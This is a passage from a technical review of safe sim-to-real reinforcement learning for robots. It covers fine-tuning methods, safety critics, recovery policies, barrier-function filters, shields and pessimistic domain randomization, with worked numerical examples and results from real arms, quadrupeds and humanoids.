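This condition means that the robot can always do at least as well over the next step as V_sim predicts. Let ε be the largest difference between V_sim and the best possible real values. Yin and colleagues prove that, under this condition and for small enough H, the policy's return falls short of the best possible by at most γ^H · ε, ignoring constants and errors in any learned model. An earlier bound without this condition was γ^H · ε / (1 − γ^H). With γ = 0.99 and H = 4, the new bound is 0.96ε and the old one is about 24ε.

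The condition fails if the simulator lets the robot pass through a place where a real wall stands. V_sim then ranks the states next to the wall as close to the goal, and a policy with a short horizon drives the robot up to the wall and keeps it there. A longer horizon could help the policy find the way around but would need more real data.

Yin and colleagues tested simulation-guided fine-tuning on a real Franka arm with five tasks: hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. They had no realistic model of the towel or the ball, so they used the simulated puck for both. Policies without real-world training did poorly on all five tasks, even when trained with domain randomization, with a memory, or with parameters fitted by DROPO. Simulation-guided fine-tuning reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% at insertion within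 two hours. Ordinary fine-tuning, including SAC, learned much more slowly, and its performance sometimes fell sharply. Adding V_sim to the reward without shortening the horizon also did worse than simulation-guided fine-tuning.

As and colleagues found that SAC fails with common settings and works with delayed policy updates, which is consistent with the poor results for SAC. Neither study compared the delayed version with simulation-guided fine-tuning, so it is unclear which would learn faster on the same task. Simulation-guided fine-tuning requires a reward at every step, which Yin and colleagues calculated from measured object positions.

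### What to freeze and what to update

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) freezes more of what the robot learned in simulation. Its system, SimDist, trains separate networks in simulation to interpret sensor readings, predict next states, predict rewards and estimate values. On the robot, it predicts where many possible action sequences would lead and executes the best one. Real data update only the network that predicts next states. This update is ordinary supervised learning, because the robot soon observes the actual next state, and no training target contains an estimate of future value.

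The team tested SimDist on two assembly tasks with a UR5e arm and on a Unitree Go2 crossing a Teflon-covered slope and a layer of memory foam. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, it typically scored about twice as high as any other method. On the slope, the original network predicted that a foot would hold where it slipped. After fine-tuning, the network predicted the slip, and its error on a recording it had not trained on fell from 0.076 to 0.019.

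Two standard fine-tuning algorithms, RLPD and IQL, often collapsed. On the arm, they received a reward only for success, whereas SimDist used a more informative reward learned in simulation, which may explain part of its advantage there. On the Go2, all methods used the same learned reward. Simulation-guided fine-tuning, tested only on the arm, did not collapse but learned much more slowly than SimDist.

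When Levy and colleagues also updated the value network with real data, the robot lost what it had learned in simulation. But freezing the values learned in simulation also limits performance, which stops improving once those values no longer distinguish good real behaviour from very good behaviour. Levy and colleagues expect that near-perfect success may require updating some of them.

*SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite when fine-tuning a simulated Go2 in a second physics engine. With a frozen critic, the policy failed to reach a good gait, and the critic's final error was 0.2, compared with 0.007 when it could adapt. The difference may come from how the methods use the critic. *SLowRL* used PPO, which judges an action by whether it turned out better than the critic expected in that state. If the critic overestimates a state by 5, any action there seems 5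 worse than it is. This error cancels when a planner compares several actions from the same state, but PPO usually learns from only the one action it took in each state.

Daneshmand and colleagues' method updates both networks but restricts how they can change. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, where B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, training then adjusts 512 numbers instead of 65,536. B starts at zero, so the first policy on the robot is identical to the one from simulation. On a real Go2 learning to jump, this method raised the average reward from −19 to −7 in an hour, while the reward levelled off near −15 when all the weights were updated. This is evidence that on-policy fine-tuning is possible on hardware, although they consider PPO's need for fresh data a significant bottleneck. They tested only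 flat ground, and rougher terrain may need a less restricted correction.

SAC's random exploration is risky for a humanoid. In *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot always executes the policy's average action, and random actions are tried only in a learned model of the robot. The model combines the known equations for rigid bodies with a network for contact forces and friction. A model made only of neural networks failed in simulated tests. It predicted impossible body heights for actions unlike those in its data, and the critic's error exploded.

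Plain SAC, PPO and a variant of TD3 all collapsed in the same simulated tests. They too had only the average actions to learn from, so they got no evidence about other actions, and they may have done worse than they would have with normal exploration.

The team began with a policy that failed on a real Booster T1 humanoid. After 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright, walked more smoothly and kept a steadier speed. Each round collected at most eight seconds of data, and the robot then waited while the computer updated the model and the policy, so collecting a few minutes of walking data required several hours and frequent battery changes.

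## Why is learning on the real system dangerous, and how can the danger be limited?

Fine-tuning on the real system can break the robot even as it steadily improves the policy, because the policy has to try actions with uncertain results. The danger has several causes, and a safeguard against one may not protect against the others.

### Where the danger comes from

Algorithms such as SAC choose actions partly at random, because they can't discover a better action without trying it. Even if only one random action in 10,000 is dangerous, a robot that acts 50 times a second takes one every 200 seconds on average. A robot arm can break objects, knock them out of reach or damage itself in a collision, as Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *Failure-Aware RL*. They generated typical failures in simulation by adding noise to the actions of a policy already trained on the task.

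Learning can be dangerous even when actions are chosen without randomness, because the behavior that earns the most reward is often close to a physical limit. Walking fast takes nearly all of the motors' torque, and reaching fast leaves little time to brake. In the main experiment described below, a KUKA arm trained only for reward on the real system learned to speed up, overshot its target and ran into its joint limits.

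A safety critic estimates future cost the way an ordinary critic estimates future reward, so it needs examples of harm. If no accident has happened yet, every recorded cost is zero, and the critic learns to predict zero cost even for driving into a wall. Researchers must therefore either wait for accidents or stage them. Li and colleagues staged them by remotely steering a real Franka arm into the failures they expected during learning. This took 10 to 20 minutes per task.

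A limit on average cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, still allows a single disaster, such as a fall that destroys the robot. Other training methods that discourage violations only on average have the same weakness. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tested a walking policy for the Unitree H1 humanoid. During training, exceeding a joint or torque limit ended the episode with some probability. The finished policy still exceeded torque limits about three times a second in simulation and nine times a second on the real robot.

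Finally, a policy can lose safe behavior it learned earlier. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) describes this for constrained policy optimization, an algorithm that looks for the largest gain in reward among small policy changes whose predicted cost stays within the limit. When a simulated robot switched from a tap task to a button task, safety violations jumped, although the definition of safety was the same. They jumped again when the button task returned later, so the policy had not retained what it learned the first time.

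### A safety critic and a brake on forgetting

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward-seeking and forgetting together. Its method, SCDA, trains a policy in a widely randomized simulator and then continues training it on the real robot. SCDA treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process, with one critic for reward and another for safety cost.

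The critics supply two gradients. The reward gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises reward fastest, and the safety gradient is the direction that lowers cost fastest. SCDA chooses between them according to the current cost:

- If the cost is clearly above the limit, the policy follows only the safety gradient.
- If the cost is clearly below the limit, the policy follows only the reward gradient.
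- If the cost is near the limit, the policy follows a combination of both.

During simulated training, the limit was 0.12 with a slack of 0.03, so "near the limit" meant a cost between 0.09 and 0.15.

When the angle between the two gradients is at most 90°, SCDA takes their weighted average. At larger angles, a step along one gradient partly undoes progress along the other. SCDA then removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other before averaging:

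g_r − (g_r · g_c / |g_c|²) g_c and g_c − (g_c · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r,

where g_r is the reward gradient and g_c the safety gradient.

Suppose a policy has only two weights, with reward gradient g_r = (3, 0) and safety gradient g_c = (−1, 1). Their plain average is (1, 0.5). Its dot product with g_c is −0.5, so this update would raise the cost. The correction changes the two gradients to (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 1), which average to (0.75, 1.25). The dot products of this new average with the original gradients are +0.5 for safety and +2.25 for reward, so both improve. This holds only for small steps and accurate gradients, and a safety critic from simulation can be as wrong on the real robot as a reward critic.

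To limit forgetting, SCDA adds the elastic weight consolidation penalty that continual domain randomization used between training stages, (λ/2) · Σ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼ*)². Here θⱼ is weight j, θⱼ* is its value at the end of simulated training, and Fⱼ is its importance. SCDA estimates Fⱼ by running the finished policy in the randomized simulator and averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability of its actions. With λ = 1, moving a weight 0.1 away from θⱼ* adds a penalty of 0.05 if Fⱼ = 10 but only 0.0005 if Fⱼ = 0.1.

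The penalty applies only to the policy, so both critics can still learn the real rewards and costs. It also keeps the policy's actions close to those from simulation, which indirectly limits exploration. But F measures how much a weight affects the policy's actions, whether or not those changes affect safety.

### Five strategies on a KUKA arm

The main test used a KUKA LBR iiwa 14 arm, which had to reach one of four targets and stay there. Ten times a second, the policy received the distance to the target along three axes and the angles of two joints, and chose a speed for each joint of up to 20° per second. The first joint could turn 150° either way from upright, and the second could turn 80°. An episode lasted ten seconds, or ended early if a joint reached its limit. At full speed, the second joint could go from upright to its limit in four seconds.

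Simulated training ran for 200 rounds of 64 episodes, with 20% sensor noise and with joint stiffness and damping between 10 and 1,000. The policy then adapted to one target at a time, with ten rounds of ten episodes for each, or at most 67 minutes of movement for all four. For this stage, the team cut the cost limit to a tenth of its earlier value. They ran each strategy five times on the real arm and five times in a simulator matched to it, with similar trends:

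| Strategy | Trains on cost after transfer | Penalizes weight changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot transfer | No further training | No further training | Reached joint limits for some targets |
| Domain adaptation | No | No | Slightly higher reward, then overshot into the limits |
| Continual domain adaptation | No | Yes | Slightly higher reward, then overshot into the limits |
| Safe domain adaptation | Yes | No | Met the stricter limit on average but overfitted to the current target |
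| SCDA | Yes | Yes | Met the stricter limit on average and kept its skill on other targets |

Neither strategy that trained only on reward recovered after it began to overshoot. Josifovski and colleagues attribute this to the arm learning to speed up, but their reward function may also have contributed. The reward at every step was minus the distance to the target, and reaching a joint limit ended the episode. An arm that stayed 0.2 m from its target for the last 60 steps would lose another 12 in reward, while one that hit the limit would lose nothing more. Without a safety cost, hitting the limit early could therefore give a higher total reward. The safety cost, distance times remaining steps, is also 12 here and cancels that advantage. Ordinary fine-tuning might do better with a reward that penalizes early endings.

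The weight penalty did not prevent these crashes. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) reports a similar result for simulated robots that suddenly lost the use of a joint. Elastic weight consolidation, which is designed to reduce forgetting, did not by itself keep the robots within their speed limits, while constrained policy optimization, which is designed to enforce such limits, did not stop them from forgetting what they had learned.

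Safe adaptation without the weight penalty adjusted fastest to a new target. On the real arm, however, it began each new target with a much lower reward than the other strategies because it had fitted itself to the previous target. Only SCDA improved on zero-shot transfer when reward and cost were combined over all four targets.

In exchange for this safety, SCDA approached targets more slowly and sometimes kept away from a target that lay close to the second joint's limit. The weight penalty also slowed learning where the simulated policy was already unsafe, because it preserves bad behavior along with good.

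In a harder test, the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box without hitting the stand underneath it. The joints were stopped 10° before their mechanical limits, so the arm could learn from a violation without being damaged. After 100 real episodes with the box in one position, grasping success rose from 20% to 60%. In the matched simulator, it rose from 20% to 40%. With only five training runs, chance could account for much of the difference. SCDA's only baseline in this test was zero-shot transfer.

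Both tasks were simple, and SCDA depends heavily on the randomization range. The initial policy, the safety critic and the importance of each weight all come from simulation. Josifovski and colleagues assume that changes in the real system stay within the range covered in simulation, and SCDA can't detect a change outside it. They also note that the policy may violate its limits early in training, which is harmless only because this stage takes place in a simulator.

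### Small updates and a policy that catches the robot

SLowRL, the method Daneshmand and colleagues used to fine-tune a Unitree Go2, combines low-rank corrections with a recovery policy, which is a separate controller. At every step, a filter checks quantities such as the tilt of the body. If they leave the region the designers consider safe, the recovery policy takes over and returns the robot to a stable standing position, and learning continues.

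The team trained the recovery policy in simulation, with varied masses, friction and pushes and a large penalty for failure. It doesn't depend on the task, so one recovery policy served for both trotting and jumping. The base policy was deliberately fragile. The table gives the average number of falls, collisions and joint-limit violations in a training run, over four runs:

| Fine-tuning method | Trot | Jump |
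|---|---|---|
| All weights, no recovery policy | 14.25 | 69 |
| All weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Low-rank correction, with recovery policy | 0 | 2 |

For the jump, the recovery policy prevented about three quarters of the failures, and the low-rank correction prevented most of the rest. The correction probably helped because it has too few adjustable parameters to produce rapid, jerky commands. While the robot learned to trot, the change between successive actions fell by 89% with the low-rank correction and by 39% when all the weights could change. Daneshmand and colleagues did not test the low-rank correction without a recovery policy. They also report a zero-failure rate, although their table lists two failures for the jump.

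In transfers between two simulators, SLowRL reduced fine-tuning time by 38% for trotting and 55% for jumping, an average of 46.5%. The team tested only the jump on the real Go2.

This safeguard requires knowing how far the real robot can tilt before a fall becomes unavoidable, and whether the recovery policy works from that tilt. The designers set this boundary by hand. They report that a boundary learned in simulation is often ineffective because it doesn't match real contact and balance. A conservative boundary leaves room for error but interrupts learning more often.

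### What a recovery policy does to the data

When the recovery policy takes over, its actions bias PPO's update, because PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by the current policy. A common correction weights each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. This fails if the recovery policy always gives the same command in the same state, because it then has no probability density to divide by.

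Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, avoid the ratio. Their gradient is

E[ (Σ 1[sₜ is in the safe region] · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)) · R ],

where the indicator 1[…] is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside, and R is the return of the whole episode. The sum leaves out the actions of the recovery policy, but R still includes the rewards during recovery. The main policy therefore learns whether its own actions led to a costly takeover, without learning to claim the recovery actions as its own. The proof requires that the rule for takeovers and the recovery policy stay fixed while the main policy updates. The experiments also widened the safe region gradually as training progressed.

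In simulation, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls than ordinary PPO on the half cheetah, 43 times fewer on the Ant and 21 times fewer on the Unitree Go1, with an equal or better final reward. However, each robot began with a working recovery controller, and 8.7% of takeovers on the Ant still ended in a fall. The researchers consider constrained Markov decision processes suitable where some failures are tolerable, whereas a recovery policy is meant to make falls as rare as possible.

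### Predicting trouble before it happens

A limit on body tilt can protect a walking robot, but no equally simple rule covers a robot arm that presses a connector into a socket. A safety critic can instead decide when the recovery policy should act. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train one to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

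Here c is 1 if a violation occurs now and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − c stops the calculation at the first violation. If γ is 0.9 and a violation is certain to occur three steps later, the estimate is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

The critic also outputs a measure of uncertainty, which is high for actions unlike those in its training data. SEVI lets the recovery policy act if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. A Franka arm learned to insert a USB connector in three separate sessions of three hours each:

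| Safeguard during learning | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery policy with a critic for risk alone | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI | 15 | 83% |

SEVI reduced unsafe events from about one every three minutes to one every twelve, and the arm also learned the task better. Most of the reduction came from accounting for uncertainty, since a version of SEVI that ignored it had 32 unsafe events.

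To achieve this, Shithil and Liu needed examples of failure, 200 demonstrations of recovery, and 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the two thresholds. The critic detected 82% of the runs that became unsafe in familiar conditions, but only 57% when there were extra objects on the table and the cables were rearranged. The uncertainty measure helps with unfamiliar situations but misses many of them, and the researchers do not claim that it guarantees against violations.

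Li and colleagues use the staged failures from their Franka arm to train a model that predicts the next few steps. If the predicted risk is too high, a recovery policy takes over. This reduced failures by an average of 73.1% over 50 episodes on each of three real tasks. In simulation, replacing the model with a simpler safety critic increased failures in all four tasks, including by 92% in the one with a rolling ball. Even the full method had failures in hundreds or thousands of episodes during a million simulated steps.

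They also fine-tuned the same initial policies with constrained policy optimization and two other constrained reinforcement learning algorithms. Returns were far lower than with their own method. On one pushing task, constrained policy optimization scored 156 and their method scored 4,594. They suspect that the new objective pulled the policy away from what it had learned before. SCDA may have avoided this problem because it used the same constrained objective in simulation and on the robot.

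### Shields and safety filters

A shield, or safety filter, checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. Some filters hand control to a recovery policy, while others change the action only as much as needed to make it safe. If the filter is correct, it keeps the robot safe whatever actions the policy chooses.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter allows h to shrink only at a limited rate, which falls to zero as h does. For a joint at angle q and speed v with an upper limit q_max, Muraccioli and colleagues restrict the acceleration to at most

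−λv + (λ²/4) · (q_max − q),

in the simplest version. Let λ be 10 per second and let the joint be 0.1 radians from its limit. At a speed of 0.2 radians per second, the joint may still accelerate by up to −2 + 2.5 = 0.5. At 0.4, the maximum is −4 + 2.5 = −1.5, so the joint has to brake.

Their filter applies such rules to joint angles, joint speeds and collisions between body parts, and also limits torque. It then solves a small optimization problem to find the permitted command closest to the policy's own. On the H1 humanoid, this took about 0.35 milliseconds, and the filter ran 400 times a second.

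On the real H1, the filter reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. Nearly all of this 92% reduction came from torque violations, which fell from 8.97 per second to zero, but a plain cap on torque would also have prevented them. Joint speed violations, which depend on how the real robot responds, fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second, and a second version of the filter raised them to 1.32. In simulation, where the filter's model was nearly exact, both versions eliminated every violation. The policy was also no longer learning during these tests.

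To convert torque into acceleration, the filter needs the robot's masses and the forces acting on it. The manufacturer's model of the H1 was wrong by more than 8 kg, over 10% of the robot's weight. The team corrected it as well as they could and estimated the remaining forces while the robot moved. The filter guarantees that a joint that starts within its speed limit exceeds it by at most δ/λ, but only if modelling errors never put the acceleration off by more than a known bound δ. With δ = 2 and λ = 10, the joint exceeds its limit by at most 0.2 radians per second.

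The filter also enforces only the listed limits, and keeping a robot's joints within range does not keep the robot upright. In simulated trials with a command to walk fast, every episode without the filter ended with the robot exceeding a joint limit or colliding with itself, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, neither happened, but the robot fell after about 3 seconds. On uneven ground, sometimes no command satisfied all the limits, and the system had to damp the joints or return to the policy's own commands, without any guarantee.

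### When the filter is wrong about the robot

Barrier conditions restrict only the immediate change in h. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) points out that this can miss failures that develop over several steps, such as a loss of balance after a push. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability looks further ahead. It assigns each state the value

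V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(s′) },

which is the smallest safety margin that the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. A robot that is 0.5 m from a wall and needs 0.3 m to stop has a value of 0.2 m. On a slippery floor where it needs 0.6 m, the value is −0.1 m, and a collision is already unavoidable. A filter trained for the first floor would act too late on the second.

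Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, measured how well such a filter transfers. It trained in simulation to correct the walking commands of a Unitree G1 humanoid. Li then placed a bin in the path of the real robot in ten different arrangements:

| Sensors | Collisions before fine-tuning | Collisions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Camera and laser scanner | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

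Without a filter, the robot hit the bin every time. The large difference between the sensors suggests that much of the gap came from the camera images rather than the dynamics. Li fine-tuned the filter on 157 recordings of a person steering the robot. The safety signal was the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 1 m, so the critic could learn from a close pass without a collision. This simple method works only where a sensor can measure how close the harm is.

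Another option is to check, before each action, whether the robot could still stop safely afterwards. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), this check is provably valid for a simulated car, because a stationary car is known to be safe. A learned safety value also reduced violations considerably but had no such proof. A real car would need accurate predictions of its braking distance, and a humanoid can't simply stop mid-stride.

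Adding a filter only at deployment creates a further mismatch, because its corrections can lead to states the policy never encountered in training. *CBF-RL* (2025) therefore applies a barrier filter during simulated training and adds a reward for not needing it. With the filter off, the resulting policy guided a real G1 around obstacles and up stairs under commands that made ordinary policies fail. However, without the filter, nothing checks the robot's actions, and its safe behavior depends on the simulator's dynamics.

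Some shields learn the system's dynamics instead of assuming them. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt et al., 2026) estimates transition probabilities from data and accounts for the uncertainty of those estimates. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers hidden properties of the system while it runs and blocks actions whose predicted results are too uncertain. The experiments were only in simulation, where the shield reduced safety violations under conditions outside its training range. The method also needs offline data and assumptions about the form of the safety cost.

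Such a shield has the least data when learning begins. Suppose the robot has tried an action 20 times without an accident. If the trials were independent, an accident rate of 10% would still produce this record about 12% of the time. The shield must either block the action, which prevents the robot from collecting data that could show the action is safe, or allow it before there is enough data to measure the risk.

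## Can a policy be shown to be safe before it acts in the real world?

A shield that learns from experience has little data at the start, so a developer would like evidence that a policy is safe before running it. Here, a policy is safe if its expected discounted cost on the real system is at most a limit d. The evidence can come from simulators, if the developer allows for their errors, or from recordings of another policy that already runs safely on the real system.

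### A safe average in simulation is not enough

The obvious extension of domain randomization maximizes the average reward over the simulators while keeping the average cost at or below d. A policy can meet this limit and still be dangerous in some of the simulators. For example, a policy with a cost of 1 in half of the simulators and 9 in the other half meets a limit of d = 5, but its cost is 9 on a robot that resembles the second half.

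Requiring every simulator to meet the limit separately would not solve the problem. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, construct a case in which every simulator meets the limit and the real system does not. A robot chooses between two actions, once. Either action can lead to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that gives neither. With γ = 0.9, reaching the first state costs 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9 in total. Let the limit be 5.4:

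| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulators | Chance of the costly state, reality | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Training selects the first action because it earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation, but on the real system that action exceeds the limit. Any smaller error in the simulators would have the same effect, because maximizing reward pushes the policy right up to the limit.

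Wider randomization may not create that margin. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with throttle settings from 0.4 to 0.6, then widened the range in steps until it ran from 0.1 to 0.9. Even the policies trained on the widest range broke the cost limit in a second simulator, which included tyre forces that the training simulators lacked.

### Planning for the worst dynamics

A robust constrained Markov decision process requires the policy to meet the cost limit for every choice of transition probabilities in an uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible, for example given a limited record of past transitions. A common choice is to include every next-state distribution within some distance of the simulator's prediction. Such a set includes errors that no simulator parameter could produce, but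 the developer has to choose the distance. If it is too small, the set may exclude the real system, and if it is too large, no policy may meet the limit.

These problems are harder to solve than ordinary constrained ones. The usual method trains the policy on reward minus a weighted cost, and raises the weight while the cost exceeds the limit. Under mild conditions, some weight makes the best value of this combined objective equal to the best reward any policy can earn within the limit. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) construct a two-state problem in which no weight does so once the dynamics are uncertain. They note that a method of this kind might still find the right policy, but the usual proof that it does so no longer applies.

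Part of the difficulty is that the worst dynamics for reward may differ from the worst dynamics for cost. A slippery floor may slow a walking robot most, while a high-grip floor may put the most load on its motors. The worst dynamics also depend on the policy.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm does not add a weighted penalty for cost to the reward. It reduces the worst-case cost while that cost exceeds the limit, and otherwise improves the worst-case reward. In a grid world, it met the worst-case limit, while a version that ignored the uncertainty could violate it. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) switch between the two goals in a similar way. They prove that, if the developer knows how far below the limit the best policy stays, their algorithm finds a policy that meets the limit and is within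 ε of the best in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². It took 49 to 177 seconds on four small problems, while an earlier method took 191 to 454 seconds.

Both algorithms must calculate a policy's worst-case value at every update. This can be done efficiently for some uncertainty sets, particularly when the worst case can vary independently for each state and action. But As and colleagues consider such methods hard to scale and to fit into existing training programs, so they looked for a safety margin that ordinary domain randomization could use.

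### Penalizing actions on which simulators disagree

SPiDR stands for sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization. It starts from a bound on the real cost of a policy:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γ·L / (1 − γ)) · E[D(s, a)].

D is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, which is the smallest average distance the simulated states would have to move to match the real ones. L is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. The expectation is an average over the simulators and over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs in them.

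As in the simulation lemma, the errors add up over time, but each now changes the future cost by at most L·D. With γ = 0.9, an average error of D = 0.5 cm and L = 0.2 per cm, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by at most 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.9. If the limit on the real cost is 5, a policy that costs at most 4.1 in simulation is therefore safe.

Measuring the error by how far apart the simulated and real outcomes are helps when the dynamics are nearly deterministic. If the simulated foot always lands 1 mm from the real one, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, but the Wasserstein distance is only 1 mm.

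The extra term can be added to the cost at each step. Training then uses c + γ·L·D, with D replaced by its largest value over all the simulators, and keeps the total at or below d. (The penalty used by As and colleagues has a further factor of 1/(1 − γ), which makes it more cautious than the bound requires.) The policy can meet the limit by avoiding costly actions or actions whose results the simulators predict badly.

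Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among randomized simulators:

1. Draw simulators and run the current policy in them, as in ordinary domain randomization.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to n further simulators with different parameters, and record the next state that each produces.
3. Calculate the variance of each number in the state across these n results, and add the variances to get v(s, a).
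4. Store c + λ·v as the cost of the step, where λ sets the degree of pessimism.
5. Train the policy with any algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes.

For the joint that moves by k·u, where k is 0.5 or 1.5, the variance of the predicted movement is u²/4. A command of 0.8 gives v = 0.16, and a command of 0.4 gives v = 0.04. Halving the command cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the policy learns to move more gently where the simulators' predictions differ.

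On three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the cost within the limit. Using up to 32 made training only slightly slower.

### When all the simulators are wrong

As and colleagues prove that a policy trained with the true mismatch in the penalty meets the cost limit on the real system, because every policy's penalized cost in simulation is at least as large as its real cost. The proof assumes that some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included, that the mismatch is finite, and that expected future cost changes gradually with the state. The last assumption is doubtful when a robot's foot barely clears a step or catches on it, since a millimetre may decide whether the robot falls.

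The practical method, with λ·v in the penalty, is safe only if λ·v is at least as large as the true penalty. A second theorem relates the two. With high probability,

largest mismatch ≤ C₁·v + C₂·ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n,

where C₁ to C₄ are constants, apart from slowly growing logarithms of n. The number ε limits how far the real dynamics, and each single simulator, may lie from the mixture of all the simulators. Adding simulators shrinks the last two terms but not the term with ε. The theorem also requires a bounded set of states and at least some spread in the predictions everywhere.

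The ε term covers errors that the simulators share. For example, if none of them includes the one-step motor delay of the cheaper Open Ant, they will all predict that a joint at rest moves as soon as it receives a command. Their predictions may agree closely, making v small, and still all be wrong. Disagreement between simulators reflects uncertainty about the parameters that the developer varied. It indicates missing physics only if that physics matters most in the same situations as those parameters.

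The three-state example shows how much depends on λ. The states are numbered 0, 1 and 2, so with many samples v is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second. The penalty is slightly larger for the safer action because v also includes the randomness inside each simulator. At λ = 3.6, the second action has a penalized cost of 4.5 + 0.9 = 5.4, and always choosing it is the only way to meet the limit. A smaller λ allows the policy to choose the first action part of the time, which is unsafe in reality, while a larger λ leaves no policy that meets the limit. The example is extreme, since the second action uses up the whole limit on the real system, but a developer could not tell from the simulators that 3.6 is the right value.

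As and colleagues choose λ partly by experiment. They estimate the typical size of v in simulation and pick a range of λ values that make λ·v about as large as the cost. They test policies on the real robot, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first deployment is safe only if the initial λ is large enough, which depends on the developer's knowledge of the simulator.

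### A race car, a Go1 and six simulated tasks

The team tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal and incurred costs for hitting obstacles or leaving the permitted area. The Go1 had to follow speed commands and incurred a cost of 1 for every time step in which any joint exceeded 75% of its angle limit, since legs that swing too far can collide. They tested policies from five training runs, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1.

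SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both robots. Ordinary domain randomization stayed within it in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware. SPiDR's extra caution did not noticeably reduce performance. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same reward in the transfer. On the car, SPiDR received more reward because its slower policies did not overshoot the goal.

As and colleagues also tested RAMU on the Go1. RAMU is a robust method that trains in a single simulator and estimates values pessimistically. With RAMU, the robot followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while with SPiDR it completed every trial. RAMU was at a disadvantage because it trained without domain randomization, and they suggest that combining the two might work better.

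Lowering the cost limit during simulated training did not make the real car safe. Even with a simulated limit of zero, the car exceeded the real limit, because the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the simulated one. A lower limit also requires the same extra caution everywhere, whereas v concentrates that caution where the simulators disagree.

In the simulated tests, the second simulator usually varied something training had held fixed, such as the length of a pole or the friction under a four-legged robot. SPiDR met the limit on all six tasks, which neither ordinary domain randomization nor training in a single simulator achieved. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on four of the tasks but much worse on the race car, whose test simulator included physics missing from the training simulator.

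These are good results for a small change to training, but they can't establish that violations are rare. A policy that failed one trial in four would still complete ten in a row about 6% of the time. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) argues that SPiDR and other worst-case methods make policies too conservative, and proposes adjusting the level of risk during deployment instead. SPiDR lost little performance on the two real robots, but its conservatism could matter in other tasks, since v penalizes disagreement even when all the predicted outcomes are equally harmless.

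### Testing a policy on another policy's data

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Dejavu, a method that tests policies trained in simulation without bounding the simulator's error. It assumes that a safe policy already runs on the real system. A candidate replaces that policy only after passing a test on recordings of the running policy, so the candidate never acts on the real system before the test.

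The test relies on importance weighting, which reweights data from one policy to estimate the results of another. Suppose the running policy takes a risky action 20% of the time, the candidate would take it 40% of the time, and the action causes harm one time in ten. In 1,000 recorded decisions, the running policy takes the risky action about 200 times and causes harm about 20 times, a rate of 2%. The candidate is twice as likely to take the action, so each harmful case counts double, and the candidate's estimated rate of harm is 20 × 2 / 1,000 = 4%. This matches its true rate, 40% × 10% = 4%.

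This calculation does not require knowing how often the action causes harm. Under the real dynamics, an action has the same probability of leading to a given outcome whichever policy chose it, so that probability cancels from the ratio. Only the two policies' action probabilities remain, and the developer can calculate these without the classifiers that DARC needed to estimate a ratio of unknown dynamics.

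Over several steps, the weights multiply. The cost at step t receives the weight

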